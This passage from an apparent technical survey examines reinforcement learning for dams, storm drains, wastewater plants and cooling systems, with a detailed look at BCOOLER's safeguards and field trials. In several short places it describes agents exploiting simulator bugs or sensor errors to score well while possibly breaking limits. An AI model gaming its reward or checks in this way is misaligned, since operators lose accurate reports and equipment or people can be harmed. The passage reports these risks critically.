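The benchmark did not give the methods equal simulation time. Each RL algorithm trained for 200,000 steps, or about 833 simulated episodes. EMODPS had 20,000 evaluations, which amount to at least 4.8 million steps if each one simulated all 240 months. Osika and colleagues set both limits based on when the results stopped improving, so more training might not have helped the RL algorithms. Still, the benchmark does not establish which method is better with equal simulation time.

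Even a perfect Pareto set would include only the trade-offs that the designers listed. Osika and colleagues mention that Sudan may benefit from flood regulation, but none of the four rewards measures flooding or the condition of the river. Policies that the algorithm ranks equally could therefore have very different effects on people living beside the Blue Nile.

### A separate agent for each reservoir

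In the Nile benchmark, one policy controls every dam. Each reservoir can instead have its own agent, which acts on local measurements and reports from its neighbours. *MARLIN* (Fu, Lin and Xiong, 2026) combines this approach with a language model and three rules inspired by flocks of starlings.

The alignment rule encourages neighbouring reservoirs to release similar amounts, especially when their weather is similar. The separation rule penalises releases that are too similar, to keep a mistaken strategy from spreading through the network. The cohesion rule encourages reservoirs in the same ecological region to together provide enough flow for the river. The first two rules conflict, and their relative weights determine which one prevails.

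The language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, sets those weights based on weather alerts, regulations and other text. In a dry season, it gives alignment a weight of 0.6 and separation a weight of 0.1. When a storm approaches, it changes these weights to 0.2 and 0.6. It also estimates how human activity affects the share of released water that reaches the next reservoir. The RL agents, not the language model, choose the releases.

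Each agent's reward adds an adjustment from the language model to terms for safety, water supply and ecology. The formulation also lists efficiency as an objective, but the reward has no separate term for it. The supply objective is the share of local demand that a release meets, up to 100%. The ecology objective compares the combined release of all the reservoirs with the flow that the ecosystem needs. Under this definition, a high release on one river could offset a dry bed on another, although the cohesion rule partly prevents this by working region by region.

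Fu and colleagues trained the agents on hourly river flows, rainfall and farm demand from 2019 to 2023 and tested them on 2024. The first experiment used 25 reservoirs in California's Central Valley and left out the language model. MARLIN reached a final score of 78.9%, compared with 64.2% for the best of three standard multi-agent algorithms. With 15% measurement noise, it kept 91% of its performance, while centralised MPC kept 43%.

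The second experiment added the language model, 18 reservoirs in the Colorado basin and 31 dams in the Columbia system. Across seven simulated events, MARLIN responded in 3.7 hours on average, compared with 12.8 hours for the other methods. When a drought in the east coincided with a flood risk in the west, it met 94.3% of demand in the dry region (67.8% for the baseline) and scored 97.1% on a measure of flood prevention (71.2% for the baseline).

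The results on speed and number of strategies are less informative. For 1,000 reservoirs, MARLIN needed about 0.2 seconds per decision and centralised MPC needed 50. But MPC took only 0.4 seconds for 100 reservoirs, which is more than the three real networks have combined, and even 50 seconds would be quick enough for most dams. Fu and colleagues also report that on a large grid their rules produced 947 clusters of strategies, compared with 59 for a baseline, but a large number of clusters is not evidence of better flood control. In the earlier *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Reservoir Management via Murmuration Intelligence* (2025), Fu, Xiong and colleagues gave the same counts for an artificial grid in which each node held a single number and updated it by fixed rules, without any RL.

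All the MARLIN results come from simulations. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that few water managers or hydrologists have assessed the system, and that the language model relies on fixed templates for droughts, floods and normal conditions. Its possible inputs include social media alerts, such as a report of a chemical spill, and the system can change its weights within ten minutes in an emergency. The experiments do not test what happens when such a report is false or the language model misinterprets a real one.

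### Floods that are missing from the record

The figure for flood prevention is 97.1%, but a dam's safety depends mostly on the other 2.9%. MARLIN's safety objective counts the time steps in which a reservoir is above its safe level, weighted by the flood risk there. It does not measure how far the water is above that level. Two hours at one centimetre too high therefore count twice as much as one hour at two metres too high. The formulation also sets an absolute maximum level, but between the two limits it gives the agent no incentive to keep the excess small.

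A better penalty would not solve the problem if the agent rarely encountered a serious flood. The next table compares two invented policies, one that keeps the reservoir full and one that reserves space for a flood with a 1% chance of occurring in any year.

| Policy | Ordinary year | Flood year | True average | Average in a record without a flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the reservoir full | 100 | −3,000 | 69 | 100 |
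| Reserve flood space | 75 | 0 | 74.25 | 75 |

The second policy is better on average, but an agent would learn the opposite from any record without a flood. If years are independent, five years of training data have a 95% chance of containing no flood of this size. Hourly measurements do not help much, because five years of them provide more than 40,000 data points but still cover only five flood seasons. A 13-year test, the length that Salaorni and colleagues used, would also miss the flood 88% of the time, and the policy of keeping the reservoir full would then score very well.

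Climate change makes old records even less reliable. Fu and colleagues write that events once expected every hundred years now occur about every 20 years in many regions. A policy trained on data from the earlier climate would keep the reservoir full, but at the new frequency the average for doing so would fall from 69 to −55, while the average for reserving space would still be about 71.

Engineers can generate thousands of artificial years of river flow with more floods than would occur naturally, as long as they correct for the extra floods when they calculate averages. This gives the agent practice, but the frequency and size of the artificial floods come from a statistical model fitted to the same short record. The most severe floods matter most, and the model's errors are largest for them.

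Another difficulty would remain even if the exact frequency of floods were known. If the penalty for a flood were 2,000 instead of 3,000, keeping the reservoir full would have the higher average, 79 against 74.25. An agent that maximises expected return would be right to keep it full, but a city below the dam might give up about five points a year to avoid the disaster. The objective has to include this preference in some way other than through the average return. One option is to maximise the average of the worst 1% of outcomes, known as conditional value at risk, but 1,000 simulated years then provide only ten examples to learn from. EMODPS has an advantage here because it scores complete simulations and can therefore include the worst year's result among its objectives, while the standard return in an MDP has to be a sum of rewards from separate steps.

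Limiting what the agent can do is a more direct protection. *Degradation-Aware Pumping Control of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that RL policies for power systems perform well on average but do not guarantee that a plant will follow its schedule in the worst case. It proposes residual RL, which adds a learned correction to the output of a fixed controller that engineers already understand. At a dam, the fixed controller could be the existing flood rule, with the correction limited to 10%. If the rule required a release of 1,000 cubic metres per second during a flood, the agent could not reduce it below 900. However, the protection is only as good as the rule, and such a tight limit would also prevent the agent from making much more room in the reservoir before a storm than the rule does.

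### Human operators still set the releases

No dam is publicly known to be under closed-loop control by an RL policy, meaning that the policy sets water releases without a person approving them. The evidence is indirect, since dam owners need not publish how they operate their dams. *Reinforcement learning applications in water resource management* (2025), a systematic review of 40 studies, found that researchers train agents mainly in simulators, and it leaves the gap between simulation and real use to future research. Roy and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the use of RL in water management had barely begun.

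Waddington (2025) studied the Waikato Hydro Scheme in New Zealand, where a human "hydro controller" decides how much power each station generates, in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimisation of a Cascade River System*. In *Reinforcement learning-based real-time control of a reversible pump turbine*, Tubeuf, Bernhardt and colleagues (2026) say that problems with training, deployment and trust still limit RL in safety-critical energy systems. Their controller operates a pump turbine in a pumped-storage plant and does not decide how much water a dam should release to a river.

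A cautious owner could begin by having the agent recommend releases while the operator decides. This would expose many everyday mistakes at little risk. But a ten-year trial has about a 90% chance of including no 1-in-100-year flood, so the owner would probably have to decide whether to trust the agent in a major flood without having seen it handle one.

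## Storm drains and wastewater treatment plants

City drains have to handle heavy rain every year, whereas a dam operator may wait decades for a severe flood. Each storm is usually over within hours. Researchers have proposed using RL to open and close valves on storage basins while it rains, and to control the air and chemicals added in sewage treatment plants. In both cases, the agents learn almost entirely in simulators, so their performance depends heavily on how accurate the simulators are.

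### Holding back stormwater

A detention basin stores runoff from streets and roofs and releases it slowly into a stream, usually through an outlet of fixed size. If the outlet has a motorised valve, a controller can hold water back while the stream is high and release it before the basin overflows. The state consists of water levels, outflows and valve positions, and the action is a new valve opening. Each time step lasts a few minutes. The reward penalises overflow and any outflow large enough to flood or erode the stream. *A review of pollution-based real-time modelling and control for sewage systems* describes a two-pond version in which the agent also observes the sediment in the water, the total rain forecast for the next 24 hours and the average tide forecast.

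Mullapudi, Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *Deep reinforcement learning for the real time control of stormwater systems*, simulated a 4 km² catchment in Ann Arbor, Michigan, with 11 connected basins. They ran the simulations in SWMM, a widely used drainage simulator, and trained the agent with deep Q-learning. In the first experiment, the agent observed the water level in the basin at the catchment's outlet and set that basin's valve to any opening from 0 to 100%, in steps of 1%. It had to keep the outflow below 0.10 m³/s and the water level below 3.5 m. They trained it on a single six-hour storm of a size expected once in 25 years, and compared three reward functions.

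| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| +1 while the outflow is within the limit, −1 above it, −10 if the basin overflows | No stable solution after 5,000 simulated storms; the valve opened and shut in rapid bursts |
| Highest when the outflow is exactly at the limit, falling smoothly on both sides | No stable solution; outflow mostly below 0.14 m³/s, with bursts near the end |
| Falls as the water level rises, and more steeply above the limits on level and outflow | Stable after 3,500 simulated storms; outflow below 0.15 m³/s and no bursts |

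Mullapudi and colleagues suspect that the first agent got stuck on a poor solution during training, but the formula also rewards releasing water in bursts. Suppose the basin has to release 0.12 m³/s on average to avoid overflowing. A steady release of 0.12 m³/s is above the limit at every step, so it scores −3 over three steps. Releasing 0.18 m³/s for two steps and nothing in the third lets out the same volume but scores −1. None of the three formulas penalises moving the valve, so the agent loses no points for wearing out the motor or sending sudden pulses into the stream.

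The third agent performed best of the three, and it kept the valve 54% open for the whole storm. A metal plate with a hole of the right size would have worked equally well, so an adjustable valve can only be worth its cost in other storms or basins. The same agent also controlled three more basins in the catchment without retraining, which is some evidence that it had learned more than a single setting that happened to work.

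In the second experiment, one agent controlled three basins. Three valves with 101 positions each have more than a million combinations, so Mullapudi and colleagues limited the agent to opening or closing each valve by 5% or leaving it unchanged, which gave it 27 possible actions. An ordinary neural network had not reached a stable reward after 25,000 simulated storms and about 52 days of computing. A network with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers during training, earned higher rewards sooner, but its rewards did not stabilise either. In the training storm, its best policy left two of the three valves at least 95% open and in effect controlled only one basin.

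Mullapudi and colleagues then tested this agent on 70 storms that lasted from five minutes to 24 hours. It clearly outperformed the uncontrolled basins in large storms, starting with ten-year storms that lasted more than two hours, but made little difference in small ones. Uncontrolled basins are an easy baseline to beat, and a simple controller that keeps the basins filled to the same fraction of their capacity did better than the RL agent. Mullapudi and colleagues accept that this controller could be the better choice for this catchment. They expect such controllers to be harder to tune by hand in larger networks with several aims, but they did not test this.

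### Forecasts and safe valve settings

Mullapudi and colleagues' agents had no weather forecast, so they could not empty a basin before the rain. *From Rule-based to Agentic* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests how much a rain warning can help. The study simulated sewers in eastern China with seven pumps, which normally start when the water in a storage tank reaches a set level. A controller based on a language model read official rain warnings and started the pumps early. Over ten storms, it reduced the total volume of flooding and sewer overflow by 77%. MPC achieved 85%, but it had access to conditions everywhere in the network and needed more than 1,000 seconds to plan each ten-minute step, so it could not have run live in that form. Tian and colleagues did not test an RL agent, and they note that RL needs plenty of good monitoring data, which most drainage networks lack.

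Forecasts and sensors are also often wrong, so Saliba, Bowes and colleagues studied an agent that has to work with uncertain inputs (*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Data for Real-Time Stormwater System Control*). As with dams, though, good average performance does not rule out an overflow in a particular storm.

*Learning Safe and Optimal Control Strategies for Storm Water Detention Ponds* (2021) addresses overflow using a model of an existing pond in Denmark. It uses Uppaal Stratego, software that combines symbolic analysis with RL. The analysis identifies which valve settings are safe under the model's assumptions, and RL then searches for the best policy that uses only those settings. In simulations, the resulting controllers were safe and close to optimal. This method protects against overflow more strongly than a penalty does, because the agent cannot trade safety for a higher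 reward. But the protection only covers storms that the model allows for, and the study left validation with real data for future work.

### Air and chemicals in a treatment plant

In a wastewater treatment plant, bacteria in aerated tanks convert ammonia into nitrate. In tanks without oxygen, other bacteria convert the nitrate into harmless nitrogen gas, and some plants add methanol to feed them. Too little air leaves ammonia in the water, while too much wastes electricity. *From Step Tests to Soft Sensors* (2026) describes aeration as one of the largest energy demands of such plants. Many controllers already adjust the air based on measured ammonia, so RL has to outperform those controllers rather than a fixed setting.

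An agent's state includes the flow and temperature of the incoming water and the concentrations of ammonia, nitrate and oxygen in the tanks. Its actions set the air supply to each tank and the methanol dose. A time step of about 15 minutes is reasonable, and the reward penalises nitrogen in the treated water and the use of energy and chemicals.

Researchers usually test controllers on mechanistic simulators, which are built from equations for the chemistry and biology. In *Predictive Control of Wastewater Treatment Plants as Energy-Autonomous Water Resource Recovery Facilities*, Neto, Mulas and colleagues (2025) tested model predictive control (MPC) on Benchmark Simulation Model no. 2 (BSM2). BSM2 simulates five reactors, a settling tank and sludge treatment equipment, and comes with 609 days of inflow data at 15-minute intervals. In their version, the controller can adjust 14 inputs and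 receives 27 measurements, but the plant has 225 state variables, so an RL agent in its place would face severe partial observability. In the older and smaller BSM1, RL agents have learned to set the oxygen supply to three tanks.

The benchmarks describe a typical plant rather than a particular one, and running a detailed simulator thousands of times is slow. A learned simulator, which predicts the next state from the present state and action, avoids both problems. It is fitted to records of one plant or to the output of a slower simulator. For drainage, *Flooding and Overflow Mitigation through a Model-free Deep Reinforcement Learning* trains its agent on two learned simulators, partly to reduce the training time.

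A learned simulator is only reliable in conditions similar to those in its data. Bøhn, Eidnes and Jonassen (2025), in *Machine learning in wastewater treatment*, fitted several models to a pilot reactor at Veas, Norway's largest treatment plant, but did not train an agent. They had five and a half months of measurements and kept the last fifth for testing. When the models estimated the nitrate leaving the reactor from other measurements, the one with the lowest mean squared error on validation data (1.96) had the highest of all the fitted models in the test period (6.80), mainly because the water temperature had changed with the season. A simple running average had an error of 4.42. The sensors also produced meaningless readings for about an hour a day while the reactor was being cleaned, and an agent trained on such data might learn to respond to them.

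### How small prediction errors grow

Bøhn and colleagues trained their forecasting models to predict one ten-minute step, then tested them six steps ahead. After the first step, a model has to predict from its own earlier predictions, so errors accumulate, a problem known as compounding error. An RL agent needs much longer sequences of predictions, because it has to learn how a dose affects the water hours later.

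Suppose a simulator overestimates the nitrate by 2% at every step, and each prediction is proportional to the one before. After 24 steps, which is four hours in ten-minute steps, the prediction is too high by a factor of

1.02²⁴ ≈ 1.61

or about 61%. This assumes that all the errors point in the same direction and that nothing in the process corrects them. If each error were equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, the typical error after 24 steps would be only about 10%.

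The process itself matters even more. In the next table, each step is assumed to add a new error of 2 percentage points to whatever remains of the old error.

| Share of the old error carried into the next step | Error after 6 steps | Error after 24 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4% | 4% |
| 100% | 12% | 48% |
| 102% (the example above) | 13% | 61% |
| 110% | 15% | 177% |

In the first row, the process is stable and the effect of a disturbance fades quickly, as it does in a tank flushed with fresh water. The last row resembles a process close to failure, in which a small change leads to a larger one. After six steps, all the processes except the first are fairly similar, so a short test would not reveal how inaccurate the simulator becomes over a day. The simulator would also be least accurate near a failure, when an operator most needs it.

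Training an agent makes these errors more harmful because the agent looks for the actions with the highest predicted reward, and some actions rank highly only because the simulator overestimates their reward. Suppose 20 dosing schedules all cost the same in reality, and a simulator estimates their costs with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 5%. On average, the schedule with the lowest estimated cost will appear to save about 9%, although its true saving is zero. A more thorough search finds larger errors, so with 1,000 schedules the apparent saving rises to about 16%.

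Operators of a real plant may never have let the oxygen fall below a certain level, so a simulator fitted to their records has to extrapolate below it. If it wrongly predicts that the ammonia stays low, the agent will learn to cut the air and save electricity. This failure could happen even if the reward were exactly what the designers want. None of the drainage and wastewater studies described here documents an agent doing this, so for treatment plants it is still a prediction based on how training works. But it has happened elsewhere, as when the Riverraid agents described earlier exploited a simulator bug by stopping their plane.

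One common defence is to train several simulators on different samples of the data and penalise the agent wherever they disagree. This does not help where the simulators all make the same mistake, which can happen if none was trained on data from the coldest months. Designers can also simulate only short sequences or keep the agent close to actions that appear in the records.

### A digester simulated for one day at a time

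Yunus, Jalla and colleagues used the last two defences in *Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Supervisory Control of a Full-Scale Anaerobic Digestion Facility* (2026). They studied five large tanks in which microbes turn sludge into biogas, at a plant in the southeastern United States. Feeding the tanks more can produce more gas, but overfeeding makes them acidic and can stop the process. Each day, the agent chooses how much sludge and how much grease and food waste to add. It observes eight variables, including temperature, acidity and the ratio of fatty acids to alkalinity, which rises when a tank is becoming unstable.

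The main part of the reward is the day's gas production, measured in standard deviations from the average, minus 2 if the acidity or the ratio is outside its safe range. An unstable day with gas production 2.5 standard deviations above average would therefore score +0.5, while a stable day with average production would score 0. The full reward also has terms for smooth feeding and loading, which may reduce the incentive to accept instability in exchange for more gas.

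Yunus and colleagues adjusted a mechanistic simulator to match the plant, used it to generate 3.7 years of daily data, and trained the agent on 2.7 years of that data. They used batch-constrained Q-learning, which restricts the agent to actions similar to those in the data and so leaves it less room to exploit errors in the simulator. They also treated every day as the end of an episode, which they say was to avoid compounding error.

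This second choice, making each episode last one day, is a serious limitation because the agent learns only about that day's reward, as if the discount factor were zero. Sludge stays in these tanks for about two weeks, so a large feed can increase gas production today and cause trouble next week. The agent can react when the measurements start to deteriorate, but it has not learned to plan for the delay, and such planning is the usual reason for using RL.

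The evaluation has the same limitation. Yunus and colleagues kept the recorded condition of the tanks fixed, changed only the feeding and estimated the gas with another model fitted to the simulated data. The agent produced 0.35% more gas in a simulated year that it had not seen. With a year of real plant records, the estimated gain was 2.7%, but they reported only a 52.4% probability that there was any gain. This result is a reason for caution about studies that report a gain in a simulator without estimating how wrong the simulator could be.

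### Trials on real equipment

A search for pilot and full-scale trials from 2025 and 2026 found RL experiments on laboratory bioreactors, but no RL agent controlling a full-scale wastewater plant or a city's storm drains. Unpublished trials may exist. *Full-Scale Development and Piloting of a Hybrid Digital Twin for Wastewater Operations* (2024) describes a full-scale pilot of a machine-learning nutrient controller, but does not identify the method as RL.

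Moving a policy from a simulator to real equipment is easier when the physics is simple. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Intelligent Water Level Control*, an agent trained in simulation ran on a cheap Arduino microcontroller and held a water level to within 0.05 cm. It tracked the target 22% better than a conventional controller. But a small tank of water lacks the bacteria, seasonal changes and unmeasured chemicals of a treatment plant, so this result is little evidence of how well a policy would transfer to one.

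Some of the obstacles are not technical. *Artificial Intelligence for Optimising Water Management and Control in Critical Infrastructures*, a thesis on aeration control, includes interviews with fifteen regulators, utility managers and researchers in Italy, France and the Netherlands. The barriers identified in the interviews included fragmented governance, limited infrastructure and a lack of knowledge about AI.

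Suppliers are already marketing RL to water utilities. According to WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*, RLCore's agent first learns from historical data in a warm-up phase, and operators can later take over manually. They may need to when they know the load on the plant is about to rise but the agent's data doesn't show it. A utility could give the agent some of this information, such as a factory's discharge schedule, but only if somebody records it in a form the agent can use.

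## Cooling plants run by a learned controller

The best-documented trials of learned controllers on working equipment come from cooling plants, where experiments are relatively low-risk. If a learned controller picks bad settings, the building usually warms up slowly, and the old controller can take over within minutes. Many plants already have the necessary sensors and remote controls, and an electricity meter measures most of what the owner wants to reduce.

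In a large building, chillers make cold water, and pumps send it to units in which fans blow warm indoor air over cold coils. The chillers transfer the heat to a second loop, the condenser water, which cools by evaporation in towers outside. Colder water from the towers reduces the electricity the chillers need, but the towers use more electricity to produce it. The balance that uses the least electricity overall depends on the weather and on how much heat the building produces. Most plants make such decisions using fixed rules, called the sequence of operations. These rules switch machines on and off and give each one a setpoint, which is a target (such as a water temperature) that the machine's own simple controller tries to hold.

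### From advice to direct control at Google

Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, described a system that gave recommendations to the operators of Google's data centres. They trained a group of neural networks on records from thousands of sensors to predict power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total energy use divided by the energy used by its computers. Two more groups of networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to keep the recommendations within operating limits. On a live data centre, the system cut the energy used for cooling by 40%. On a typical day of testing, PUE went back up as soon as the engineers turned the recommendations off.

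The same saving is a smaller share of the whole building's energy use. Evans and Gao equate it to a 15% cut in overhead, the energy that does not reach the computers. In a building with a PUE of 1.12, overhead is 12 units of energy for every 100 the computers use, so a 15% cut saves 1.8 units out of 112, or 1.6%. Google published the result in an announcement rather than a scientific paper, and *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that later researchers criticised the 40% claim for its lack of peer review and reproducibility.

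Operators complained that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, so Google let the system act directly. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, explain that every five minutes it predicted the effects of many possible actions and chose the one with the lowest energy use that met its safety constraints. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) wrote that the algorithm managed several data centres "all by itself". Google's own account puts more weight on supervision and lists eight safeguards:

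- continuous monitoring for violations of the safety constraints
- automatic transfer to a neutral state after a violation
- gradual transfers, to avoid sudden changes in the plant
- a check of each action in the cloud and another at the site
- constant communication between the cloud and the plant
- removal of actions whose effects the networks predict with low confidence
- the old rules as a backup
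- an override that operators can use at any time

Over nine months, the savings in electricity per unit of cooling grew from 12% to about 30%. Gamble and Gao attribute this growth to the increasing amount of training data. They had also restricted the system to a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for reliability. But the baseline was the sites' own performance before AI control, so the comparison cannot separate the controller's effect from that of other changes, such as a repaired chiller.

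It is debatable whether this system used RL. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as RL without a public primary source that rules out predictive control. However, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the core of its RL algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres. This paper is also far more detailed than Google's two announcements.

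### How BCOOLER chooses an action

Luo and colleagues, mostly from DeepMind and Google, worked with Trane, a supplier of building management systems. Their agent, BCOOLER, controlled two chiller plants, one serving a university campus and the other a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Cooling demand varies more in such places than in a data centre because people come and go.

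Every five minutes, BCOOLER reads 50 measurements, such as temperatures, water flows and which machines are running. Its action has 12 parts. At one site, these included a temperature setpoint for each of three chillers, the flow of condenser water, and the number of pumps and cooling towers to run. The reward is minus the energy the plant uses during the step.

BCOOLER treats comfort and equipment safety as constraints rather than as part of the reward. The next section compares constraints with penalties. BCOOLER can check the 59 constraints on its actions before it acts. Another 24 apply to later measurements, such as the highest temperature the chilled water will reach, so it has to predict whether an action will satisfy them.

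Ten neural networks each take the 50 measurements and the 12 parts of a possible action, and predict the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value of each of the 24 constrained quantities. The networks have the same design but start from different random weights and receive the data in different orders. Their predictions tend to be similar for situations that are common in the data and to differ for rare ones, so the standard deviation of the predictions is a rough measure of uncertainty. BCOOLER retrains the networks every day on all the data so far.

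To choose an action, it first generates combinations of settings that satisfy the 59 action constraints. Four values for each continuous setting would give about 10 million combinations without the constraints. The program discards forbidden settings as it builds each combination and keeps at most about 100,000. Most of them are close to the previous action, with a few further away. It has about a minute to score them all, using three rules in which μ is the mean of the ten predictions, σ is their standard deviation, and α sets the degree of caution:

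- keep an action only if μ + ασ is within the limit for every constrained quantity
- usually, take the remaining action with the lowest μ + ασ for power
- in 5% of steps, explore by choosing at random, with a preference for a low μ − ασ for power

Luo and colleagues set α to 1. The table shows three invented candidates, with a limit of 45°F (about 7°C) on the chilled water.

| Candidate | Power, μ and σ (kW) | Highest temperature, μ and σ (°F) | Temperature, μ + σ | Within the limit |
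|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 and 5 | 44.0 and 0.4 | 44.4 | Yes |
| B | 285 and 25 | 44.2 and 0.6 | 44.8 | Yes |
| C | 270 and 10 | 44.6 and 0.7 | 45.3 | No |

BCOOLER removes C, which has the lowest predicted power, because its mean temperature is too close to the limit. In an ordinary step, it adds the standard deviation to the mean predicted power, which gives 305 kW for A and 310 kW for B, and it chooses A. B has the lower mean, but the networks' predictions for it vary more. When BCOOLER explores, it subtracts the standard deviation instead, which gives 295 kW for A and 260 kW for B, so it favours B. If B turns out to use only 260 kW, the agent has learned something useful, but if B uses 310 kW, the experiment has wasted a little electricity for five minutes.

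This is a simple form of safe exploration. BCOOLER explores on about 14 of its 288 steps a day, and only among actions whose predicted outcomes stay within the limits. The main risk is that the prediction is wrong. If the errors were normally distributed and σ measured them accurately, an action that only just passed the test would still have a 16% chance of breaking that limit. With α = 2 the chance would drop to about 2%, but BCOOLER would also have to reject B. A mild setting is reasonable here because building managers can tolerate an occasional small violation of a temperature limit, but it would be harder to justify at a dam.

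The 15-minute horizon is short for RL. Facility managers found a fixed horizon easier to understand than a discount factor, and short forecasts need less data. But chillers must not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so stopping one has consequences well beyond the forecast. The engineers therefore wrote separate rules for the number of chillers and left the other settings to the learned part. BCOOLER did not control the order in which the chillers start, which affects their wear over several weeks.

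### Two live trials

Each trial lasted three months. BCOOLER and the existing rules controlled the plant on alternate days, so both worked under similar weather and weekly patterns of use. The researchers left out the first two hours after each switch, when the previous controller's decisions still affected the plant. They also grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load and compared the controllers only within each group. This design is much stronger than Google's comparison with past performance.

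BCOOLER saved about 9% of the energy at one site and 13% at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* attributes the 9% to the campus and the 13% to the mixed-use building. BCOOLER stayed within the limits about as often as the old rules did. Trane had tuned those rules before the trials, so BCOOLER might save more at an average plant.

The savings were smaller in hot weather and at high load, when a plant uses the most electricity. Luo and colleagues suggest that the agent has fewer choices to improve when machines run near full capacity. Suppose a plant runs for half the hours at 200 kW, where the agent saves 15%, and for half at 800 kW, where it saves 5%. The average of the two percentages is 10%, but total consumption falls by only 7%. Luo and colleagues weighted their groups by time, so if they averaged percentages in this way, the published savings could overstate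 the energy saved. The trials also took place between the hot and cold seasons, and a full summer might give a lower figure.

Savings rose during the trials, possibly because the agent had more data, but the weather also changed and the engineers fixed software faults. The results are therefore for an agent with a team of experts correcting it. Luo and colleagues did not run ablations, which are tests that remove one component at a time to measure what it contributes, because the trials were too short to test each version in a range of weather. The results therefore do not show whether, for example, the benefit of daily retraining justified the effort. The *Survey* counts BCOOLER as two field experiments and not as a broad rollout.

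### Models that ignored the controls

At first, the networks predicted energy use well, but their predictions barely depended on the actions. They had learned from less than a year of records, collected while fixed rules controlled the plant. Many settings rarely changed, so the weather and the cooling load were enough to predict energy use. Standard accuracy measures did not reveal the fault, but a model with this fault is useless to an agent that has to compare actions.

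Records can also be misleading about an action's effect. If the old rules ran a second pump only on hot days, energy use would be high on days with two pumps. A network could not use these records to separate the effect of the pump from that of the heat.

To detect the problem, the researchers wrote tests based on engineering knowledge. They took one recorded situation, changed a single setting, and checked whether the prediction changed as it should. For example, two chillers use more energy than one at a load of about 200 tons (a ton of cooling is roughly 3.5 kW), but less at 800 tons. The early models had not learned this. The average score over a few dozen such relationships became the main criterion for deploying a new model.

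Two changes helped. The engineers gave each group of predictions only the relevant inputs, although this sometimes increased the ordinary prediction error. They also trained the networks only on data from days when BCOOLER was in control, even though the old rules had produced about ten times as much data. Varied actions were evidently more useful than a large number of similar records. But one plant yields only about 300 records a day, and the managers expected the agent to match the old rules within a few weeks.

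### Drifting sensors

Temperature sensors slowly lose their calibration, and their readings jump when a technician recalibrates them. At one site, the chilled water had to stay at or below 45°F at the main supply sensor. A chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the main one, so a setpoint of 45°F produced a main reading of 43°F. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the main reading to 45°F and avoided unnecessary cooling.

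Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it may well have been, but the two readings do not show which sensor was wrong. If the chiller's sensor read too high, the water was at 45°F. If the main sensor read too low, the water was at 47°F, and BCOOLER was breaking the limit while every record showed it complying. The reward would encourage this mistake, because warmer water takes less energy to produce. In the tomato garden described earlier, the agent had to walk to the bucket to get a false reading, but here the sensor would have drifted on its own. A separately calibrated thermometer would show which reading was correct.

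Repairing the chiller's sensor can also cause trouble, because a setpoint of 47°F then produces water at 47°F and the learned correction becomes wrong. After a month of operation, one new day is only about 3% of the training data, so a controller retrained daily on all the data would adapt slowly. The chiller's efficiency also changes, falling gradually as mineral deposits and dirt build up and recovering immediately after cleaning. During the trials, engineers also made several changes to the software that passes BCOOLER's commands to the machines.

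The researchers found missing values, physically impossible readings, sensors stuck at one number, and measurements in different units from the limits that applied to them. They compiled a checklist at the first site, which sped up work at the second. Automatic checks caught many faults during operation, but others became apparent only when someone studied BCOOLER's behaviour or the plant stopped accepting its commands.

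### An incomplete list of limits

Before the trials, Trane and the facility managers listed the limits that BCOOLER had to stay within, which nobody had needed to do before. A manager can recognize a problem when they see it, but writing the list requires anticipating every such problem and expressing it as an inequality. Some limits were complicated. For example, one maximum temperature depended on other measurements and on values that the manager could change.

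The old rules make the list of limits harder to write because they satisfy many requirements that nobody has written down. If the plant has never run a pump against a nearly closed valve under those rules, nobody has had a reason to forbid it. An agent that compares up to 100,000 combinations of settings every five minutes is much more likely to find one that does this, especially if it saves energy. A missing limit therefore has the same effect as a faulty reward, because the agent can score well while damaging the equipment.

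Most of the errors that Luo and colleagues describe were limits that were too strict or contradicted each other. For example, one rule might require a flow of at least 2,000 gallons a minute when two chillers run, a second might allow no more than 1,800 with a single pump, and a third might permit only one pump at night. On a hot night with two chillers running, no action would satisfy all three. Conflicts like this sometimes left BCOOLER with no permitted action, and the engineers had to trace the cause and ask Trane which limits were necessary. They found other mistakes by comparing BCOOLER with the old rules, which sometimes produced good actions that BCOOLER's limits prohibited.

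Revising the list during operation worked because people were watching closely and mistakes had small consequences. This approach relies on the managers noticing a problem in time. They are likely to notice a warm clinic, but extra wear on a compressor might not be visible for months.

### Handing control back

The old rules remained the default. An operator had to switch on AI control before the building management system would accept BCOOLER's recommendations, which the system checked and could modify. Control returned to the rules automatically if a measurement broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or if BCOOLER produced no action. Trane and the researchers could each also switch BCOOLER off whenever they were uncomfortable with its recommendations, and Trane then had to switch AI control back on by hand.

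The automatic handback protects against bad decisions whose effects show up in the measurements in time to correct them. It would not have reacted to a main sensor that read too low, because it uses the same readings as the agent. The old controller must also be able to recover the plant from the state the agent leaves it in. Fixed rules can cool a warm building, but a dam operator who takes over a full reservoir in the middle of a flood has few good options. A controller can also check actions in a simulation before carrying them out, as the section on power grids explains.

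### Values for actions nobody has tried

BCOOLER could improve its data by experimenting a little every day, but many operators would not allow even that. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control* (2020) warns that trial and error in a live data centre could overheat servers and shut them down. Its agent instead trains on models built from recorded data. Offline RL also avoids such experiments, but it has to assign values to actions missing from its data.

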